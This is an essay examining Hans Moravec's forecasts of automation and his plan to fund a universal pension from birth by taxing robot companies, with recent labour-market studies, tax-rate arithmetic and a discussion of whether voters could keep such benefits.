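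Other researchers have found the same weakness in hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 2026) showed that unemployment since late 2022 had risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially for the young. People in those occupations weren't losing jobs any faster, but were taking longer to find new ones. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026) found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen most in exposed occupations. Fewer contracts were ending too, so total employment at firms that used AI heavily was no different from that at other firms.

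The largest estimate of job losses comes from a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, summarised by Irwin and Brown. By November 2026 the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend implied. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The 700,000 figure is more reliable than the 1.5 million, which is based on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring may account for part of the shortfall.

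### The studies that find little

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark and linked their answers to official pay records. Chatbots were common by 2024 and saved users about 3% of their time on average. The effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data ruled out changes larger than 1%. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found in March 2026 that unemployment among highly exposed workers in the United States had not detectably risen.

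The summer of 2026 was a good time to check whether AI was harming recent graduates' job prospects, because AI use at work had become widespread and a new class was entering the job market. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no unusual rise in their unemployment rate that June, July or August, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't searching made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader measure showed no significant increase either.

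In a report for the Budget Lab at Yale, Martha Gimbel and three colleagues measured how quickly the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's launch. Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* reports that the mix had changed slightly faster than after the arrival of computers and the internet, but that the acceleration began before ChatGPT. An update on 14 October 2026 again found no link between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the researchers concede that their method could miss small disruptions, though not large ones.

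These results conflict less than they seem to. Even 1.5 million missing jobs would be under 1% of US employment, too few to reshape the mix of occupations. Unemployment figures can also leave out the graduates who weren't hired. Those who work in a café or return to university aren't unemployed, and those who have never worked aren't counted as unemployed programmers because they have no previous occupation. Payroll records would show the lower hiring in all these cases.

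The rankings of occupations by AI exposure are weaker evidence. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that results can change with the measure chosen, and that exposed occupations also differ from others in the extent of pandemic over-hiring, the effects of tariffs and their reliance on immigrants. AI is probably reducing entry-level hiring in some office jobs, but how much of the decline it caused is still uncertain.

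### Capability on paid projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects, which clients had paid for, at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025 (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

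A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that 41.3% of freelancers have lost their work. The projects come with a clear brief, whereas much of an office job is working out what the brief should be. A client also has to check every result to find the failures. Still, the jump took only 13 months. The Danish data end in 2024, so they cover a period when the agents were far less useful.

All of these projects are done on a computer, far from the base of Moravec's triangle. The order he predicted now looks wrong for the jobs that AI threatens soonest. White-collar employment is shrinking while manufacturing employment grows, and no robot in ordinary use can do a cleaner's full range of chores.

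Moravec was less consistent about the order in which jobs would be automated than the triangle suggests. According to *The Futurist*'s summary of the book, he placed factory work first, then office tasks such as accounting and customer relations, then research, engineering and executive decisions by about 2040. But in the 1993 essay he wrote that computers were already replacing clerks, secretaries and managers, and he listed law and research beside janitors and construction crews without saying which would go first. He also knew that reasoning was easier for machines than movement, so he should have expected office jobs to be affected early.

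Moravec's triangle fits one part of the evidence. Within occupations exposed to AI, the job losses are among beginners while experienced staff are still secure, so AI seems to be affecting the most junior office jobs first.

### Displacement or adjustment

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate roughly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, a forecast that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that recoveries from earlier automation are a poor guide because AI improves faster than people can retrain and covers many mental skills at once. A displaced farm worker could learn factory work, which tractors couldn't do, but a junior analyst who retrains as a paralegal may find that the same model can do that job too. Moravec made the same argument about universal robots.

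Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what AI can do from how fast organisations change, and expect people to move into directing and checking AI systems. The Budget Lab's researchers see their results as closer to this view. Computers and the internet took decades to transform workplaces, and firms in law, finance and medicine still have to settle questions of liability, privacy and data. The researchers' favourite example is radiologists, who are busier and better paid than ever even though AI can outperform them at reading scans.

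The economist Jason Furman, who ran the White House's Council of Economic Advisers when it had roughly 35 staff, estimates that about ten people with AI could handle much of its analysis. But making work cheaper can increase demand for it. EconoTimes also cites Casey Mulligan, another former council economist, who said that AI tools he built in two federal offices had increased demand for economists.

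The adjustment case fits the employment record better so far. But it relies on slow adoption, and AI agents have improved so much since 2025 that the time firms take to reorganise may not protect workers for decades. Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, so it is too early to call it wrong.

Several developments would help decide between them:

- Experienced workers start losing exposed jobs. A hiring freeze for beginners could be caution or high interest rates, but layoffs of productive senior staff would suggest that firms no longer need them.
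- Entry-level hiring stays low after interest rates fall and the economy picks up. A recovery would point to an ordinary slowdown.
- Young people shut out of office work end up in worse-paid jobs or none. If they find comparable pay elsewhere, the economy is adjusting.
- Firms that adopt AI grow without hiring. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, use data from 41 countries to separate the extra demand for workers that comes from higher productivity from the demand lost when AI takes over tasks.
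- Employment among people aged 25 to 54 and the labour share both fall while output grows quickly. A recession can lower employment, but it doesn't come with rapid growth.

The last of these would be the clearest sign that Moravec's sequence had begun, because output would be rising while employment fell.

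## Taxing robot companies to pension everyone

Moravec believed the United States could reach his universal pension by expanding Social Security, which pays retirees mostly from a tax on current workers' wages. In the 1993 essay, he expected the baby boomers' retirement to leave too few workers to support the system, so the government would add money from general taxes, which companies also pay. As robots took over industry, corporate tax could cover more of the cost, and the government could gradually lower the retirement age until it reached birth.

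In Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, from about 1993, Moravec said the retirement age would come down one bracket at a time, retiring workers whom automation had already shut out of the job market. The plan in his book was largely the same. Hughes (2003), in *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future*, quotes a passage from the book about "Social Security pension payments begun at birth". Moravec accepted that the payments could be called something else, but he liked "pension" because he was describing the retirement of the whole human race.

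### Dividends, trusts or taxes

Moravec expected voters to reject the simplest option, leaving the dividends to existing shareholders. The economist Robin Hanson was more comfortable with it. He was writing about an economy run by copied human minds, which raises the same problem. Hughes reports that Hanson thought people could live well on a small, diversified portfolio of shares. If some people had no shares, Hanson preferred taxing the copies to banning them.

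The other option came from James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards. He wanted to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. Anyone who squandered the stock could work for other people, but most people would live on the income. Moravec thought this was less radical than it sounded, because Americans already owned most of the country's capital indirectly through pension funds.

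Moravec still favored taxes. "Despite my free-market reflexes, I think this is the only answer", he told Blair about redistribution. He saw no point in giving people incentives to work harder when they could never match the machines.

Later writers have mostly gone back to proposing broader ownership. *The AI Debate We Need* (Mahroum, 2018) describes the economist Yanis Varoufakis's plan for a "universal basic dividend", in which society holds shares in every corporation and pays out the returns equally. In IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world*, the labour economist Richard Freeman says workers should own part of the capital that replaces them. He concedes that governments could tax the owners instead, but says societies aren't moving that way. Freeman's plan suits a half-automated economy better than Moravec's fully automated one, because a company with no employees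 can't have an employee share plan.

### What tax rate would pay for it?

Suppose the government pays every American, children included, what the average retired worker gets from Social Security, and raises all the money from capital income (profits, rents, interest and other income from ownership). The rate it needs is:

tax rate = (pension per head ÷ GDP per head) ÷ capital share

The average retired worker's Social Security benefit in January 2026 was $2,071 a month, according to Axios' *Social Security benefits to increase 2.8% in 2026* (2025), or $24,852 a year. The Social Security Administration's *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) projects that Social Security will cost $1,697 billion in 2026, which the agency's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* puts at 5.3% of GDP. GDP is therefore about $32 trillion, or $93,600 for each of roughly 342 million people. Paying every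 person the average retired worker's benefit would take 26.6% of GDP.

The table uses 46% as today's capital share, which is the share of nonfarm business income that doesn't go to workers. Corporate profits are a much smaller tax base, at 11.1% of GDP in the Congressional Budget Office's *By the Numbers* (2026).

| What the government taxes | Share of GDP | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate profits, 2026 | 11.1% | About 240% |
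| All capital income, 2026 | 46% | 58% |
| All capital income, near-total automation | 95% | 28% |
| The same, with GDP per head doubled and the pension unchanged | 95% | 14% |

Moravec specified corporate taxes, but the first row shows that no corporate tax could fund his pension today. The rates in the later rows are more encouraging, but they understate the tax needed for two reasons. First, part of capital income replaces worn-out machines and buildings, and a government that taxed this part away would shrink the economy it depends on. Second, wage taxes would disappear along with wages, so taxes on capital would have to fund everything else the government does. At the pace of spending reported in The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), federal programmes other than Social Security cost about another 18% of GDP. Adding them raises the 28% rate to about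 47%, before counting state and local government.

A 47% tax is high but not absurd, and the rate would fall if the economy grew faster than the pension. The pension in this example is also generous to families, since a couple with two children would receive over $99,000 a year.

Actual receipts fall far short of the pension's cost of $8.5 trillion a year. The White House's *Analytical Perspectives Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) puts all federal receipts for 2026 at under $5.5 trillion. The Fiscal Times reports that corporate tax receipts fell by $86 billion, or 24%, in the first nine months of the fiscal year. That implies receipts of about $270 billion for those months and perhaps $360 billion for the full year. Shared equally, the year's receipts would give each American about $90 a month. Retirees will get nearly that much extra in 2027 from Social Security's annual inflation adjustment alone,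 which averages $75 a month according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026).

### Retirement ages and taxes since 1999

Moravec was right that ageing would strain public pensions. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the number of people over 65 for every 100 of working age rose from 21 in 1994 to 33 in 2024, according to the OECD's *Public pensions*.

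Governments have responded by making people work longer. Americans could claim a full Social Security pension at 65 in 1999, but those born in 1960 or later must wait until 67. Congress passed that increase in 1983, so the age was already due to rise when Moravec proposed lowering it. Across the OECD, the average normal pension age in 2024 was 64.7 for men and 63.9 for women. OECD's *Executive summary* projects 66.4 and 65.9 for people who started work that year. Denmark, which ties its pension age to life expectancy, is on course to raise it to 74, although Euronews' *Retirement ages today vs the future* (2026) reports that it may loosen the link.

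People are working longer because robots haven't replaced them, and governments can't distribute the output of machines that don't exist yet. So this trend doesn't show that voters would refuse earlier retirement in a robot economy.

The next step in Moravec's plan, topping up pensions from general taxes, has barely begun in the United States. Payroll taxes still provide about 91% of the income of Social Security's retirement fund. The fund has been drawing down its reserves since 2021, and the Social Security Administration projects that they will run out in the last quarter of 2032, when the fund's income would cover only 78% of benefits. Congress already uses general taxes this way in Medicare, where they pay 75% of the cost of coverage for doctors and prescription drugs.

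Corporate taxes have fallen since the book came out, while Moravec's plan would need them to rise. The federal rate was 35% in 1999, and Congress cut it to 21% starting in 2018. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) shows corporate receipts of $197 billion in the first seven months of the fiscal year, down from $255 billion in the same months a year earlier and only slightly more than the $190 billion from customs duties. Individual income and payroll taxes brought in 85% of total federal receipts.

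An earlier report, the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for December 2025* (2026), partly explains the fall. A 2025 law allowed companies larger deductions for certain investments, including machinery, so a company can owe the least tax in the years when it is automating fastest. The office also doesn't expect corporate profits to become a larger tax base. In February 2026 it projected that they would slip to 10% of GDP in the early 2030s while wages and salaries stayed at 42%.

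No large economy taxes robots or AI systems to fund a universal pension. Bill Gates suggested a robot tax in 2017, and the European Parliament rejected one that year. South Korea reduced a tax break for automation equipment. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, though it imposed no new tax. Senator Bernie Sanders revived the idea of a robot tax in 2025.

Public ownership has got further, but on a small scale. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2025, the Marshall Islands began paying citizens about $200 a quarter from a US-financed trust fund. The same 2025 law that cut corporate receipts also put $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. This is closer to Albus's trusts than to Moravec's pension. If the money earns 5% a year after inflation, it will be worth about $24,000 after 65 years, slightly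 less than one year of the average Social Security benefit.

### When economists would tax robots

A robot tax slows the displacement of workers by making it more expensive to use a robot instead of a person. Moravec, by contrast, wanted displacement to continue and proposed taxing the income it produced.

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles find that a robot tax is justified only temporarily. Their model has routine workers, whom robots can replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. Older routine workers can't retrain, so a robot tax helps them by supporting their wages. Young people can choose non-routine careers, and once the older workers have retired, the best robot tax is zero. This result depends on non-routine jobs surviving. Moravec's fourth generation of robots would do those jobs too, so young people would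 have no safe career to choose.

In *Robots Are Us* (2015), Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues show how automation could make later generations poorer even though machines keep improving. In their model, young people save part of their wages, and those savings pay for the next generation's capital. Programmers' wages rise at first, but their software lasts, and the accumulated code eventually reduces demand for new work. Wages then fall, so the young save less and investment falls. In some versions of the model, output and consumption end up lower than before. Transfers from the winners to young workers can prevent this.

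The danger of investment collapsing depends on the assumption that investment comes out of wages. Moravec's robot companies would reinvest their own earnings, so the economy could keep growing even if no human saved anything. But people without wages or shares would still get none of the growth.

Economists have long been wary of heavy taxes on capital because less investment eventually means lower wages. After full automation there are hardly any wages to protect. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that full automation also removes a check on inequality. As long as capital needs workers, a growing stock of machines makes labour relatively scarce and raises wages, which limits the owners' share of income. That share can keep growing once machines can do all the work. Trammell and Patel favour steeply progressive taxes on capital, but capital can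 move abroad, so countries would have to cooperate.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood favour taxing consumption rather than robot companies when AI first displaces labour, because human owners still have to spend their income to enjoy it. A consumption tax stops working if AI systems come to own resources and use most of them for their own growth, since human consumption would then be a small part of the economy. The government would have to tax the systems directly, which they compare to harvesting a growing stock. Taking more now leaves less to grow, so the best rate depends on how much people value income today over income later.

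### Could competition eliminate the tax base?

Ownership raises a similar problem. According to Dewdney, Moravec expected that companies that pay their owners would lose to companies that don't. Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes one way this could happen. Hedge fund managers get rich by taking a cut of the money they invest, so an automated fund that took no cut would have an advantage over them.

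The advantage of reinvesting compounds. Suppose two companies start at the same size and each earn 10% a year on their assets. One reinvests everything, while the other pays out three percentage points and grows at 7%. After 50 years the first company is about four times as large as the second, whether those three points went to shareholders or to the government.

Unlike a dividend, a tax has to be paid by every competitor in the country, so competition within a country needn't destroy the tax base, but competition between countries could. Moravec expected poorer countries to attract robot industries with lower taxes, since a factory without workers doesn't need a trained population nearby. Communities that taxed too heavily would lose their companies and learn to ask for less. For countries that couldn't protect themselves, he suggested to Blair that international rules require a robot company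 to pay tax to the local population wherever it settled.

Governments have tried a version of this. In 2021, about 140 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions. Even the full 15% would be little more than half the rate needed to fund the pension alone under near-total automation.

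Profits are also harder to tax if companies reinvest everything. If the law lets a company deduct the cost of new machines immediately, as American law now largely does, a company that spends all its earnings on them has no taxable profit. Moravec's companies would do this, so funding his pension would then require taxing their output or assets, or ending the immediate deduction.

So his prediction rules out the simplest tax but still leaves a tax base. It is a bigger problem for Albus's trusts, because a share in a company that never pays its owners is worth very little. This is a good reason to prefer taxes, though Moravec doesn't seem to have given it.

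The prediction itself may be wrong. *Ascended Economy?* also argues that people should remain "the stockholders of last resort", because human investors fund the first companies, which fund the others. Few people would invest in a company that promised never to return any money. An ownerless company would have to start with a gift, or end its owners' control once it could fund itself.

### Can voters keep their pensions?

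Moravec's plan depended on humans keeping the vote and never extending it to robots. He wrote that voters' main job in the twenty-first century would be to protect their retirement benefits. People who gave up their legal status as humans would lose the vote and the pension but would get a severance payment large enough to set up a home in space.

He didn't expect voting to be enough. Companies would have corporate law built into their motives, including human rights and antitrust rules, and would have to act together against any company that broke the law. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived in Elon University's predictions database, Charles Platt objected that this adds a second set of rules to deal with robots that break the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable", Moravec agreed, and he said everything would depend on how people designed it. By 2026 he no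 longer expected built-in rules to hold, which leaves voting as the main safeguard.

Moravec's main evidence that people could live well on income from other people's work was the Persian Gulf. In Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, oil paid for foreign workers, whom he compared to robots, while citizens received free education and health care and undemanding government jobs. The comparison remains in the book, and Case reports that Moravec recommended the arrangement to developed countries. His other model was Switzerland, where prosperity and generous welfare had taken the desperation out of work.

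Neither model tests his plan. Swiss citizens control their government, but most of them work and pay taxes, while Gulf citizens receive oil money but have little control over the governments that distribute it. Kuwait's parliament was the strongest of the three until the emir suspended it in 2024. When oil revenue collapsed in 2020, Saudi Arabia tripled its sales tax to 15% and ended a cost-of-living allowance for state employees. Gulf benefits have lasted for decades, so rulers can have reasons to share wealth with people who can't vote them out, but they can also reduce what they share.

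Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make the pessimistic case in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Governments funded by oil have less reason to invest in their people than governments that need productive taxpayers. If AI does the work, every government and large company could also have less reason to invest in people. Norway avoided the problem, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

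*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond money. States also need people as soldiers, officials and police, who can refuse to cooperate. Once machines fill these roles, elections could continue while governments have less and less reason to respect the results. Moravec described another way for voters to lose control. He expected companies to model human psychology well enough to steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". He presented this as marketing, but the same customers would vote on the companies' taxes.

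The evidence behind the oil comparison is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Michael Ross and others have answered that the damage appears after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income from foreign companies. If Ross is right, the danger is greatest where the state collects the money directly, as it would under Moravec's plan.

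Another reply is that supporting everyone would become very cheap. If GDP per head grew tenfold, paying every person today's average Social Security benefit would cost less than 3% of GDP, so a government would need only a slight preference for keeping its people comfortable. This is a strong argument that pensions would be affordable, but it doesn't give people any way to insist on payment. They might also reasonably want more than a 2026 pension in an economy ten times as rich.

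Retirees show that people can hold political power without working. Social Security's retirement fund paid benefits to 62.3 million people at the end of 2025, and politicians are reluctant to cut those benefits. But retirees paid into the system for decades, and younger workers defend it because they expect to collect too. People who had received a pension from birth could not defend it by citing past contributions.

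Alaska is a closer test, because its residents vote and did nothing to earn their dividend. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap, and the legislature has since set the amount in yearly budget fights instead of following the old formula. Voters have kept the dividend but haven't protected its value. Hughes gave it as $1,500 in 2003, and in 2025 it was $1,000.

This suggests that people should secure their claim while employers and governments still need them, and write it into institutions that are hard to change. Moravec's plan instead lowers the retirement age only after automation has pushed people out of work. Congress will face an early version of the choice by late 2032, when it must find new money for Social Security or let benefits fall by 22%.
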